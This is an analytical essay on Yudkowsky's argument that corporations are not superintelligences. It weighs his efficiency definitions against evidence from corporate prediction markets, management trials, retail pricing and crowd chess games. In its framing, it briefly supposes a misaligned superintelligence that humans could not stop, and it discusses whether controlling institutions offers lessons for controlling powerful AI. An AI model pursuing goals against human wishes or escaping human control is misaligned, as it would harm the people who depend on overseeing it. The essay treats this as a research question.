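# Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that corporations are not superintelligences

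## The claim that corporations are already superintelligent, and Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. He has argued since the early 2000s that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. He worries about superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If such a system were misaligned, with goals that conflict with what humans want, people might have no way to stop it.

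Some critics respond that corporations are already misaligned superintelligences. A corporation can design things that no single person could, it can outlive its founders, and its aim, usually profit, is not human welfare. Yudkowsky replied that corporations are not superintelligences because they make errors that individual humans can see and, on many tasks, do no better than their best member.

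### Three uses of the claim

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, noticed that people who call corporations misaligned superintelligences draw quite different conclusions. Some say corporations are the real danger and need much tighter control. Others say corporations have made humanity far richer with fairly minor side effects, so we needn't fear misaligned superintelligence much. Still others say that society keeps corporations more or less in check, and that we might learn from its methods how to control AI.

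The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a BuzzFeed essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), that corporations are the real danger. He began with Elon Musk's story of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and ends up covering the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought the story was a poor forecast but a good description of technology companies, which also try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors. The imaginary AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its course of action is a good idea. Chiang wrote that we already live among machines without insight and "we just call them corporations". The people who run corporations may have insight, but he thought capitalism does not reward them for using it. He was therefore far more worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a superintelligent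 AI.

Chiang's comparison is about motives. He does not claim that a company thinks better than a person, so showing that companies blunder would not refute most of his essay. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang more directly in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that companies and future AIs may both optimise for one thing and neglect everything else people value. But he argued that this likeness is no evidence that the AIs will not arrive, just as the likeness between stars and fusion power plants is no evidence that fusion power is impossible.

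Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had earlier paid more attention to corporations' abilities. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, rated the risk of a robot takeover as "very small" and pointed to corporations as the artificial agents that already share our world. A corporation has goals, makes plans and uses its resources to carry them out, which satisfies a standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent. Kuipers took Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 to show that a large company is a separate agent from even its most powerful member. But he called corporations intelligent, not superintelligent, and said they lack imagination. He considered individual humans far better at inventive design, remarking that people rightly revile "design by committee". Although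 Kuipers advocated the analogy, he had already conceded part of Yudkowsky's later objection to it.

The reassuring version appears in Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, which calls corporations "sociopaths" that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good. Katja Grace, who helped found the research group AI Impacts, later developed this line of thought more carefully. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) most clearly expresses the hope of learning from corporations. It discusses how far the problem of controlling institutions resembles that of controlling powerful AI, and whether anyone has ever solved it.

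### How the reply took shape

Yudkowsky's first recorded answer is a 2011 comment on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, under a post titled *The UFAI among us* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI", an older term for misaligned AI). The post asks readers to imagine an AI that uses people as components and gives each of them part of a task, then tells them that they probably already belong to one. It also describes the corporation as poorly designed, because it passes information down a hierarchy well but up it badly. A reader asked whether governments and some religions should count as unfriendly AIs too. Yudkowsky replied that he found it "quite amusing" that people of a certain political bent applied the label to corporations but not to large organisations they had less wish to attack. In his view, they were diverting effort from a neglected catastrophic risk to a political struggle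 that already had millions of participants. He made no argument about efficiency, and a reader could accept all of his objections and still think the label accurate.

In remarks that a critic quoted on LessWrong in 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute at the time, defined a superhuman intelligence as an agent at least as good as humans at just about every skill, from proving theorems to social manipulation to composing music. He said that organisations beat the median human at some things, such as digging oil wells, but not at everything. He added that they consist of brains that have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse. The critic objected that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, and that modern organisations also run on warehouses of computers. The first objection has some force, since being unable to compose music doesn't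 make an oil company unintelligent.

The concept of efficiency avoids this difficulty by measuring an agent against the agent's own goals. Yudkowsky described it on Arbital, a website for explanations that he co-founded in the mid-2010s. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines the term and ends with a short argument about corporations, while *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, also on Arbital, compares the two ability by ability.

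The dates are uncertain. Both texts circulate in copies with no date or byline, though Yudkowsky wrote most of Arbital's material on AI and readers generally credit him with these. Much of the first text also appears, almost word for word, in an unsigned comment under the AI Impacts article, so the comment can't be older than the article's publication on 21 January 2016. The comment omits a "not", so an attitude recommended on Arbital to everyone except grandmasters is recommended to grandmasters instead. Yudkowsky probably posted the comment, but anyone could have pasted it in. The longer text discusses how well a company would have played the board game Go in 2010. The writer probably chose that year because the program AlphaGo had beaten a top professional in 2016, so the longer text likely dates from 2016 or 2017. The definitions may be earlier.

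### Two kinds of efficiency

An agent is efficient relative to you in some domain if it never makes a real error that you could systematically predict. Yudkowsky defines one kind of efficiency for errors in belief and another for errors in action.

Epistemic efficiency is about beliefs. Suppose that an agent estimates some quantity $X$ and announces the estimate $\hat{X}$. Let $I$ stand for everything you know, including the announcement. The agent is epistemically efficient relative to you in that domain if, for its estimates there,

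$$E[\hat{X} - X \mid I] = 0.$$

Given your information $I$, the expected error is zero. Since you know the estimate $\hat{X}$, this means $E[X \mid I] = \hat{X}$, so your own best guess is the same number.

The formula puts no limit on the size of the error. Yudkowsky's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence would not know the exact number, and its estimate could be far off. But you could not have good reason to expect the estimate to be 10% too high. The superintelligence could also use any reasoning that led you to expect this, and it would already have corrected its estimate.

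The closest everyday example is the short-run price of a heavily traded share. Such prices are often wrong, as crashes show, but people cannot reliably predict 10% moves over the coming month in the shares of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index. Yudkowsky adds that if someone earns steady money by selling options with a simple strategy, we should suspect them of "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller", making small gains most of the time until a loss eventually wipes them out. This case shows why the definition uses the expected error. You might know that a price will turn out slightly too high in eleven months out of twelve, but if the loss in the remaining month cancels the gains, the price has no average bias for you to correct.

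Instrumental efficiency is about choices. Let $U$ be the agent's utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is by the agent's own preferences. Let $s^*$ be the strategy it chooses, and $S$ the set of strategies that you can think of and that the agent could carry out. The agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you in that domain if

$$E[U(s^*) \mid I] \;\geq\; \max_{s \in S} E[U(s) \mid I].$$

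In words, the agent's strategy does at least as well in expectation as the best one you can come up with. Here $I$ includes the fact that the agent chose $s^*$, which can change how you rank the strategies. For example, an amateur playing chess against a modern program may see it make a move that looks weak. Before the program played that move, she would have ranked it below her own favourite. Now she should conclude that the move is stronger than it looked or that her favourite has a flaw. Her only explanation for the move is that it gave the best chance of winning, because she can't attribute it to a habit such as tending to advance pawns.

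Efficiency is always relative to an observer and a domain. When Yudkowsky wrote, he thought that even the best chess programs were not yet so strong that a grandmaster with hours to study the position had to assume every apparent mistake was actually a good move. The same program could therefore be efficient relative to the amateur but not to the grandmaster, and outside chess it would be efficient relative to neither.

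Yudkowsky mainly uses the concept to reason about hypothetical AIs, such as the paperclip maximizer, his stock example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow plan X, and you can see that plan Y would yield more paperclips. You should doubt that it will choose X, though it may not choose Y either, since it may know of a still better plan. If it does choose X, either Y had a hidden flaw or X will turn out better than expected. Few people would make the same assumption about a company, whose apparently foolish choices may really be foolish.

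### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's texts contain two separate arguments against calling corporations superintelligences. The first rests on efficiency:

1. A superintelligence would be efficient, both epistemically and instrumentally, relative to every human in nearly all domains.
2. In many domains, some humans can predict a corporation's errors, or can think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chose.
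3. So in many domains corporations are not efficient relative to every human.
4. So corporations are not superintelligences.

The other rests on a comparison with the best member:

1. On tasks that people cannot split into pieces and work on at the same time, a corporation performs at about the level of its best member, or below it.
2. A superintelligence would far exceed the best human on nearly all tasks, including most of these.
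3. So corporations are not superintelligences.

The two arguments are independent. A company might do no better than its most brilliant employee and still be efficient relative to nearly everyone outside it. A company might also design an aircraft that none of its engineers could have designed alone, and then build it even though outsiders could see there was no market for it.

The efficiency argument starts from the premise that a superintelligence would be efficient, which is less obvious than it looks. Arbital describes an agent that is efficient in all domains, relative to all of humanity, as "almost surely superintelligent", but the argument needs the reverse inference, from superintelligence to efficiency. The reasoning about the star supports this inference, because a superintelligence would already have found any correction a human could find. A reader's comment on Arbital turns this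 into a short proof. Assume that an AI corrects every bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. If a human could predict such an error, the superintelligence could too, and would have removed it. This works if "superintelligence" means better than humans at everything. If it means better at *nearly* everything, a superintelligence could still have a few blind spots. The case against corporations therefore needs errors across a broad range of decisions, not just a few famous blunders.

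Yudkowsky's evidence for visible errors is mostly familiar and anecdotal. A company's share price often rises at once when it fires its chief executive or gives up a policy that many investors had long known to be a mistake. Investors who spot such a mistake usually trade on it until the share price reflects it. After that, they have nothing more to earn from knowing about it, and they cannot change the policy itself without winning control of the company. A company can therefore keep making a widely recognized mistake even when its shares are efficiently priced. Researchers have studied such decisions in enough detail to test how common the pattern is.

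He also appeals to what people find believable. We would dismiss an uncle's boast that he can predict General Motors' stock price, but we do not dismiss out of hand a claim that a certain company could raise its discounted future cash flows by 10% by acting differently. This is weaker evidence, because it shows only that people do not believe companies are efficient, and they could be wrong.

The theoretical point is better. Economic theory does not predict that companies will be instrumentally efficient. Yudkowsky argues that if they were, anyone could reliably get the best nuclear power plant that humans can imagine by writing a contract that tied a company's profit to the quality of the design. Nobody can do this. A defender of corporations might blame the contract, since quality is hard to specify in advance, but would then be conceding that a company's skill at making money cannot simply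 be applied to other problems.

Yudkowsky allows that a company might be epistemically efficient in a limited domain if it ran an internal prediction market with enough traders and enough subsidy. Such a market trades contracts that pay out if some event happens, so its prices serve as probability estimates. He says that extremely few companies run one, perhaps because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. These markets also don't produce plans, and he knows of no way to spend a hundred million dollars on one and get a reactor design that nobody could improve on.

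Arbital compares a company with its best member using the example of a Microsoft-sized company trying to win at Go in 2010. The company could have its strongest player play, but the other employees would add little, so it would lose to the world champion. Yudkowsky also cites the chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of opponents who chose their moves together over the internet.

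Yudkowsky concedes that corporations are "strongly superhuman" on what he calls massively parallel tasks, which a great many people can work on at once. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could alone. Much of his argument therefore depends on which tasks are like Go and which are like aircraft design. He groups big-picture corporate strategy with Go, and adds that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee and often seem worse than their chief executive. He offers no measurements for this, and someone who works in a well-run company might dispute this step first.

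The concession also means that part of the disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says that they are, but "only in a limited sense". It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed, quality and collective superintelligence, and places corporations nearest to the collective kind. But Bostrom reserves even the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

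### Efficient compared with whom?

Yudkowsky names the mistakes he sees in two of the uses that Miles describes. He calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable. He treats the claim that superintelligence will be no more dangerous than corporations as a form of the "harmless supernova fallacy", his term for assuming that an extreme thing is safe because a milder thing of the same kind is safe. He has no such name for the idea that the control of corporations might offer lessons for controlling AI, which the AI Impacts article was written to explore.

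The comment under that article has an unsigned answer, which defends the article as its author would and addresses this point. The respondent agrees that today's corporations are nowhere near the upper limit of how dangerous a superintelligence could be, and that they are not instrumentally efficient relative to the best other human institutions, such as markets, which draw on the intelligence of many more people. But the respondent adds that efficiency "looks to me like a relative attribute, not an absolute one". A corporation that is inefficient compared with a market may still be efficient compared with a particular person or group. History might therefore contain cases in which people tried to constrain, in advance, an institution that would later out-think them. Such cases would be worth studying even if no corporation has ever been a superintelligence.

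Yudkowsky's definitions allow this, because he defined efficiency relative to an observer. A corporation is not a superintelligence if *some* humans can see its errors, but for a question about control, the relevant observer is whoever has to control it. The founders who write a company's charter may be unable to foresee how a thousand lawyers will interpret it fifty years later, much as the amateur cannot foresee the chess program's moves.

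AI Impacts offers this as a hope and names no actual case. Any such case would also have to allow for the fact that when a company out-thinks its founders or its regulators, other people can still see what it is doing wrong and tell a court, a newspaper or a rival. Nobody could do this if a system were efficient relative to every human.

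## Evidence from companies: do they make mistakes that outsiders can see?

Yudkowsky's efficiency argument depends on companies making visible errors across a broad range of decisions, but he supports this mainly with anecdotes. Economists have better evidence. Some have compared companies' forecasts with rival forecasts of the same quantities, and others have measured how much companies gained, or could have gained, by acting differently.

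### Forecasts

Internal prediction markets are useful for studying a company's beliefs because they produce a second forecast to compare with the official one. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied these markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials conglomerate they call Firm X. Their earlier draft (2013) names the conglomerate as Koch Industries and gives detailed figures for all three companies. Cowgill had helped create Google's markets while working there, so he was not a detached observer.

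Google let all its employees trade, often on whether the company would meet quarterly goals such as a launch date or a number of Gmail users. Ford invited staff with relevant expertise to forecast the weekly sales of six models and guess which new car features would appeal to focus groups. Koch picked a few dozen employees to forecast commodity prices, economic statistics and political events. The rewards were small. Google's prizes were worth $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, Ford gave out several $100 gift certificates, and Koch only publicised the names of its best traders.

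Cowgill and Zitzewitz measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, which counts large misses heavily. The markets did better in every comparison:

| Company | Traders | Forecast that the market competed with | Market's mean squared error, as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 902 | Official weekly sales forecast | 0.74 |
| Google | 1,465 | Median implied by ranges that an expert drew up | 0.73 |
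| Koch | 57 | Median implied by an expert's ranges | 0.92 |
| Koch | 57 | Expert's "over/under" threshold | 0.91 |

The headline result, a 25% lower error at Ford, refers to squared error, and the typical miss shrank by only about 14%. The comparison covers just 78 forecasts, and a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if both methods were equally accurate. The Google and Koch results are statistically much stronger, but the expert forecasts used for comparison were weaker. An expert there only had to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, or name a midpoint, and may not have tried very hard. Ford's forecasters, by contrast, were professionals whose numbers the company used to plan production.

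Ford's official forecast still contained information that the market had missed. When Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimated the best weighting of the two, the market got 0.67 and the official forecast 0.38. Ford guarded the official forecast closely, and few of the traders had seen it. A manager who saw both could therefore have combined them into a better forecast than either.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz also tested whether the markets themselves made predictable errors. This test is the same as Yudkowsky's condition for epistemic efficiency, if the market's price is the estimate and the observer knows the public information.

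Google's markets failed this test at first, because traders were too optimistic. The bias was worst for deadlines. When a market put the chance of finishing on time near 50%, the contract was overpriced by roughly 24 percentage points. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success, and new employees were more optimistic than longer-serving ones. After the company's share price rose 2%, contracts on good news were priced 3 or 4 points higher, but the effect soon vanished. Ford's market in car features did worse still. Traders overpriced features that had only lukewarm support among the staff, and these features seem never to have won over the focus groups.

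Most of these biases faded as more experienced traders bet against them and made money, and as unsuccessful traders tended to drop out. By the end of the period, the errors in Google's markets and Ford's sales markets had essentially disappeared. The data on Ford's features market cover only its first 15 days, too few to show whether it would have improved. Koch's markets showed almost no bias from the start.

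These results support Yudkowsky's premise about beliefs, but they compare a company's expert with the pooled judgment of many colleagues, so they do not show that any one colleague could have beaten the expert. The optimism about deadlines is simpler evidence, because a single trader who knew that projects run late could profit from it.

The results from Koch and Google also qualify Yudkowsky's exception for companies whose internal markets have enough traders and subsidy. Koch's markets were close to efficient with 57 traders and no prize money, while Google's early markets were biased despite having far more traders and prize money. Experience seems to matter at least as much as size. As Yudkowsky expected, the markets covered a limited domain, mostly short-term questions with measurable answers. Google ran no markets on the goals most relevant to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

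### Why so few companies keep their markets

A company benefits from such a market only if it runs one and acts on it. Google once failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and traders in its market had been betting heavily against success. Another executive joked to the staff that he or she was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". The company then changed its plans for the job and filled it within the quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior managers had an internal market shut down or limited after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle.

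Yudkowsky's remark that extremely few companies run prediction markets still seems right. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, in a 2021 report for the lending company Upstart, listed more than two dozen large organisations that had tried them, including Boeing, Intel and Goldman Sachs. Most stopped after a trial. Google's first market wound down when its founders left, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, and some employees started another in 2020. Dan Schwarz, who created the second market, wrote in Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) that the trials at Google, Microsoft and various intelligence agencies "all were small".

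Monthly transactions on public prediction markets rose from $1.2 billion to over $20 billion in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*. But the companies it covers worry mainly about leaks, insider trading and reputational damage.

AI forecasters may make internal markets unnecessary. Schwarz's company, FutureSearch, entered AI systems in a play-money prediction market in January 2024, and they outperformed most of the human traders even with the models available then. He told Collier in *Behind the scenes* that the value of prediction markets is shifting to ordinary chatbots. He has an interest in this being true because he sells AI forecasts, and he gives no figures on how many companies rely on them. If a company did become epistemically efficient this way, its efficiency would come from a machine rather than from how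 it organises people.

Yudkowsky suggested that companies neglect prediction markets because the markets embarrass managers. That fits the four shutdowns, but there are more ordinary explanations too. Yagudin and colleagues point out that internal markets take effort to maintain and that it is hard to write questions whose answers would change a decision. They advised Upstart not to adopt one, except for some uses such as outside economic questions. A market that forecasts the failure of an important product may also create inside information, which would require the company to restrict its employees' share trading or tell shareholders early. So a company without a prediction market isn't necessarily making a mistake, even if its forecasts are worse as a result.

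### Management and pricing

Bad forecasts don't show that a company could have chosen a better strategy. The best evidence of that would be an experiment in which outsiders advise companies and see what happens. Economists ran such an experiment with textile firms in India.

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2010) started from the possibility that every firm already chooses its management practices optimally, and that firms that look badly run might face different conditions. Their trial began in 2008 with 17 large firms around Mumbai (J-PAL, *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*). The factory floors were often dirty and disorganised, and many firms had no formal system for storing yarn or spare parts. The cloth had oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours, so factories used an average of 19% of their manpower to check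 and mend it.

An international consulting firm gave free management advice to randomly chosen plants, and the researchers compared those plants with a control group. Because the plants were chosen at random, the two groups faced the same conditions on average. A working paper by Bloom and colleagues (2011) put the productivity gain at 11%. The later version of *Does Management Matter?* reports 17% in the first year, from better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years the advice had also led firms to open more plants. The economists concluded that lack of information was the main reason the firms had not adopted the practices earlier.

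Some members of the team went back in 2017 and reported the results in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors lacked time. But a large gap remained between the advised plants and the control plants. The follow-up makes the original result more credible and also suggests that companies can drop a good strategy after being shown it.

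This is close to a direct demonstration of instrumental inefficiency, since outsiders proposed a way of running the plants that worked better. But the trial was small, and we may learn little from weaving firms near Mumbai about the giant companies people usually have in mind when they talk about superintelligence.

In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow (2019) studied companies more like those, using sales data from American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, even though the stores' customers and competitors differed widely.

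To see why this costs money, suppose that a product costs the chain $c$ per unit and that a 1% price rise cuts a store's sales by about $\varepsilon$%, where $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1 and stays the same at every price. The most profitable price is then

$$p^* = c\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon - 1}.$$

For a product that costs the chain $1, the best price is $1.50 where $\varepsilon = 3$ and $2 where $\varepsilon = 2$, so any single price is wrong in at least one of the two stores. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated how customers respond to prices in different stores, then compared the chains' profits with what the best prices would have earned. They estimated that the median chain gave up $16 million a year.

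I would trust this number less than the Indian result, because nobody randomly changed the prices to see whether profits rose.

The estimate depends on a model of demand, and it may leave out drawbacks of local pricing, such as harm to the brand when customers discover that another branch charges less. People in the industry gave DellaVigna and Gentzkow brand image and managers' inertia as reasons for uniform prices. The chains did better at setting their overall price levels, since differences in average prices between chains were broadly what profit maximisation would predict.

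Neither study tests Yudkowsky's example, a company that could raise its discounted future cash flows by 10%. A 17% rise in a plant's productivity is not the same as a 17% rise in the firm's value, and $16 million is small compared with a large chain's sales. But the studies show that outsiders can find profitable changes in ordinary decisions, not only in famous blunders.

### Share prices and dismissed chief executives

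Yudkowsky cites no data for his claims that share prices often rise when companies fire their chief executives and that the price often "tanks" after a company does something stupid. Some arithmetic shows how a price can jump after a dismissal even if the shares were efficiently priced beforehand.

Suppose that a company is worth 100 under its present chief executive and would be worth 110 under another. Investors all know this, and they put the chance that the board will dismiss the chief executive at 5%. Ignoring interest and any reward for bearing risk, the share price is

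$$0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 110 = 100.5.$$

If the board acts, the price jumps by 9.5. If investors learn that it won't, the price falls by 0.5. Someone who buys beforehand can expect to gain

$$0.05 \times 9.5 - 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.$$

Every investor can see that the company is wasting 10, but none of them can make money just by buying the shares. The share price is epistemically efficient even though the company is instrumentally inefficient.

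The price jump on dismissal also understates the cost of the mistake. If the chance of dismissal had been 60%, the price would already have been 106 and would have risen by only 4, even though keeping the chief executive was costing the company just as much.

Real price movements are harder to interpret. The price can fall even after a wise dismissal, because the dismissal may reveal that the board has seen terrible sales figures. A rise doesn't prove that the board had been foolish for years, since the chief executive may have suited the company until its market changed. So even if prices reliably rose on average after dismissals, that would be only partial evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that companies persist in mistakes investors already know about.

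Yudkowsky notes that companies could ask investors more directly by running markets in the share price conditional on each course of action. In the example, one market would estimate the price if the chief executive stays and the other the price if he or she goes, and the exchange would cancel all trades in the market whose condition was not met. The board would see prices of 100 and 110, respectively. It would still have to be careful, because boards tend to dismiss chief executives when things are going badly, which could lower the second price even if dismissal would help. Existing public markets on chief executives' departures are less useful here because they estimate how likely a departure is, not whether it would be a good idea.

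Instead of waiting, an investor could bid for the whole company and replace the chief executive. At a price of 100.5, the bidder would gain 9.5, less the costs of the takeover. But the bidder would have to pay more than that, because shareholders who expect the takeover to succeed have little reason to sell for much less than 110. An activist investor, who buys a minority stake and campaigns for change, keeps only part of the gain. With 5% of the shares, the activist would make 0.475 if the campaign were certain to succeed. For a company worth about $10 billion, that is $47.5 million, before the costs of the campaign.

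Yudkowsky's statement that market actors cannot profit from correcting such errors is therefore too strong. Takeovers and activist investors put a rough limit on how large a mistake can become before somebody finds it worth correcting, but smaller mistakes can last for years even when investors can see them.

### Hidden costs and mixed goals

An apparent mistake may be a sensible response to costs that outsiders overlook. This is plausible for uniform prices and for the lack of prediction markets. It is less plausible for the Indian factories, where probably nobody wanted oil stains on the cloth. The plants that received advice became more productive, and their owners went on to expand.

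Another possible explanation for a company's inefficiency is that the people who run it are pursuing something other than its profit. In Arbital's example, an executive passes up a gain for the company out of fear of personal legal liability. The executive may be choosing well by their own standards, but the company is still inefficient because it misses out on money it could have made.

A deeper objection is that a corporation may not have a utility function at all. Suppose three directors, each with consistent preferences, must choose between expanding, cutting costs and selling the business. The first ranks the options in that order. The second prefers cutting costs, then selling, then expanding. The third prefers selling, then expanding, then cutting costs. By two votes to one, the board prefers expanding to cutting costs, cutting costs to selling, and selling to expanding. No utility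 function can represent the board's preferences, because expanding would have to score both higher and lower than selling.

Yudkowsky largely accepts this. Certain theorems show that an agent whose choices are consistent enough acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Arbital states that neither corporations nor the humans inside them meet the conditions of these theorems, and calls a corporation's representation of its utility function "nonexistent". This is hard to reconcile with his definition of instrumental efficiency, which measures an agent against its own preferences, because it is unclear what a company without consistent preferences is failing to achieve.

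Yudkowsky avoids this problem by making the claim about "any reasonable attempt to define a corporation's utility function", such as discounted future cash flows. The directors' votes may be cyclic, but each of their three options still has some expected effect on cash flow, and an outsider may be able to see which is best. If a defender instead inferred the company's goals from whatever it does, every choice would count as optimal, and any organisation would be efficient, however badly run. That defence would also be odd from someone who calls corporations misaligned superintelligences, since the complaint is usually that they are too good at pursuing profit.

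## Evidence from games and experiments: can a group beat its best member?

Yudkowsky's other argument is that a company cannot think better than its best member on tasks that people cannot split up. Visible mistakes alone don't settle this, because a company that makes them might still think better than any one of its staff. His example was a company playing Go in 2010, which he contrasted with Boeing designing an airliner, a task that people can split up.

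Specialists can work separately on an airliner's wings, engines and electronics for years once they have agreed how the parts will fit together. A Go move depends on the whole board, so someone has to judge the position as a whole. A thousand colleagues can offer that person suggestions, but they can't divide the judging among themselves. Yudkowsky's only evidence from an actual contest is a chess game.

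### Chess against a crowd

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. Kasparov moved every 48 hours. The crowd then had 24 hours to vote on a reply, and the move with the most votes was played. Four coaches aged 14 to 19 recommended moves. After four months and 62 moves, 51% of the voters chose to resign.

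The game was close, even though the crowd once cast 2.4% of its votes for illegal moves. Nielsen writes in *Kasparov versus the World* that Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning, and that the balance swung decisively only after move 51. One of the crowd's coaches, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, coordinated its play. She collected the best ideas from the public forum and from stronger players, and published them as a tree of moves and replies. From move 10 to move 50, the crowd always played what she recommended. Krush and Regan (1999) recount in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* that Krush herself discovered the crowd's most admired move, at move 10.

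At move 51 the voters narrowly rejected Krush's advice, which she believed would have secured a draw. Someone claimed to have stuffed the ballot box. Microsoft denied that this was possible, but two moves later another member voted repeatedly for giving away the queen, and that move got nearly 5% of the vote. Krush observed that the crowd had to find the best move and then win a vote for it, while Kasparov only had to find his. At least one error was Krush's own, since computer analysis later showed that a pawn sacrifice she recommended at move 54 gave Kasparov a winning position.

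Nielsen concludes that the crowd played better than any of its members could have alone. A chess player who commented on his essay disagreed, saying that Kasparov had really faced Krush and a few grandmasters with plenty of time to think. He put Kasparov 300 to 400 rating points above Krush and about 150 above Alexander Khalifman, a grandmaster who sent her ideas. In the standard rating system, a player rated $d$ points below an opponent can expect to score

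$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. This gives about 0.12 for a gap of 350 points and 0.30 for a gap of 150. A whole day per move should narrow the gap further, because the weaker player can look up openings and try out variations on a board. So Khalifman might have put up a long fight by himself. Both sides also used chess programs, and Kasparov could read much of the crowd's discussion.

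The game is poor evidence about whether a group can beat its best member, because Kasparov was not in the crowd and nobody had Khalifman play him alone under the same conditions. But it shows that tens of thousands of people, with expert help, did not beat the best human player, whereas a superintelligence would have.

Later crowds have had mixed results:

| Opponent | Year | Size of crowd | Computer analysis | Result for the crowd |
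|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov | 1999 | 58,000 | Used by both sides | Loss |
| Five strong players | 2006–2011 | Over 5,000 | Used by both sides | 3 wins, 3 draws |
| Magnus Carlsen | 2025 | 143,000 | Against the site's rules | Draw |
| Levy Rozman | 2025 | 225,000 | Against the site's rules | Loss |

Carlsen was the world's top-ranked player, and Chess.com, which hosted the game, predicted in *Announcing: Magnus Carlsen vs. The World* (2025) that he would "almost definitely" win. Instead, the crowd forced a draw by repetition after 32 moves (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, Chess.com). Michigan Public (2025) also reported the draw. The pieces started in a partly random arrangement, so memorised openings helped neither side much.

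The crowd nearly lost a piece on move 5, when 35% voted for a blunder that fell only 700 votes short of winning. Dane Mattson, one of the crowd's five coaches, describes in *Magnus Vs. The World Update* how the coaches listed moves to avoid before discussing good ones, and even posted memes against a tempting pawn push. The voters played it anyway on move 12. The coaches were dismayed and Carlsen was pleased, until he realised that the move was good. The crowd may have been lucky, since Mattson thought that many voters just wanted to attack the queen.

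It is harder to establish whether the crowd had computer help. Chess.com's *Fair Play Policy* (2024) forbids players to use chess programs during a game. But the policy is a general one that also forbids help from coaches, so the organisers evidently did not apply all of it. Chess.com says it can detect cheats, but it could hardly guarantee that none of the 143,000 people cheated, and one member with a program could have swayed thousands of votes by posting good analysis.

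The crowd that played Levy Rozman later that year was larger, and Rozman, an international master, was a much weaker opponent than Carlsen, a grandmaster. Rozman still won by checkmate. In *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*, TarjeiJS reports that Mattson, who coached this crowd too, said the discussion could not dissuade the majority from "capturing fever". Adding voters doesn't help much if they ignore the people who know best.

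The best case for crowds comes from the website Chessgames.com. Its team of amateurs played six games against strong players, including two former world champions of correspondence chess, and lost none. Sandler (2011), a member of the team, describes in *Correspondence Chess* how it set up separate forums for different variations and divided up the computer analysis. The team beat the grandmaster Yury Shulman after choosing a move that was not among the computer's top ten. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who lost to the team, estimated that it had played about 200 rating points better than he had.

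The opponents had computers as well, but probably far less computing power in total. Even so, these games weaken the contrast between Go and aircraft design. With two or three days for a move, people can divide part of the work by examining variations separately and comparing their findings. The team struggled most in the opening, where computers were of little use and many members voted for a favourite line and then stopped taking part. Whether a task can be done in parallel depends partly on how much time people have and how well they organise the work.

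### Experiments with small groups

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals since the 1920s. Most of the experiments that AI Impacts summarises compare a group with a typical individual, which tells us little about the best member. Suppose that 15% of people can solve a certain puzzle, and that a group solves it whenever at least one member can. A group of four then succeeds with probability

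$$1 - 0.85^4 \approx 0.48.$$

The group succeeds about three times as often as the average person, although nobody in it thinks better than they would alone. So although Shaw found in 1932 that groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did, those groups may only have matched their best members.

Shaw's experiment also suggests how a group could beat its best member. On two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them. The cleverest member of a group can therefore benefit from colleagues who catch mistakes.

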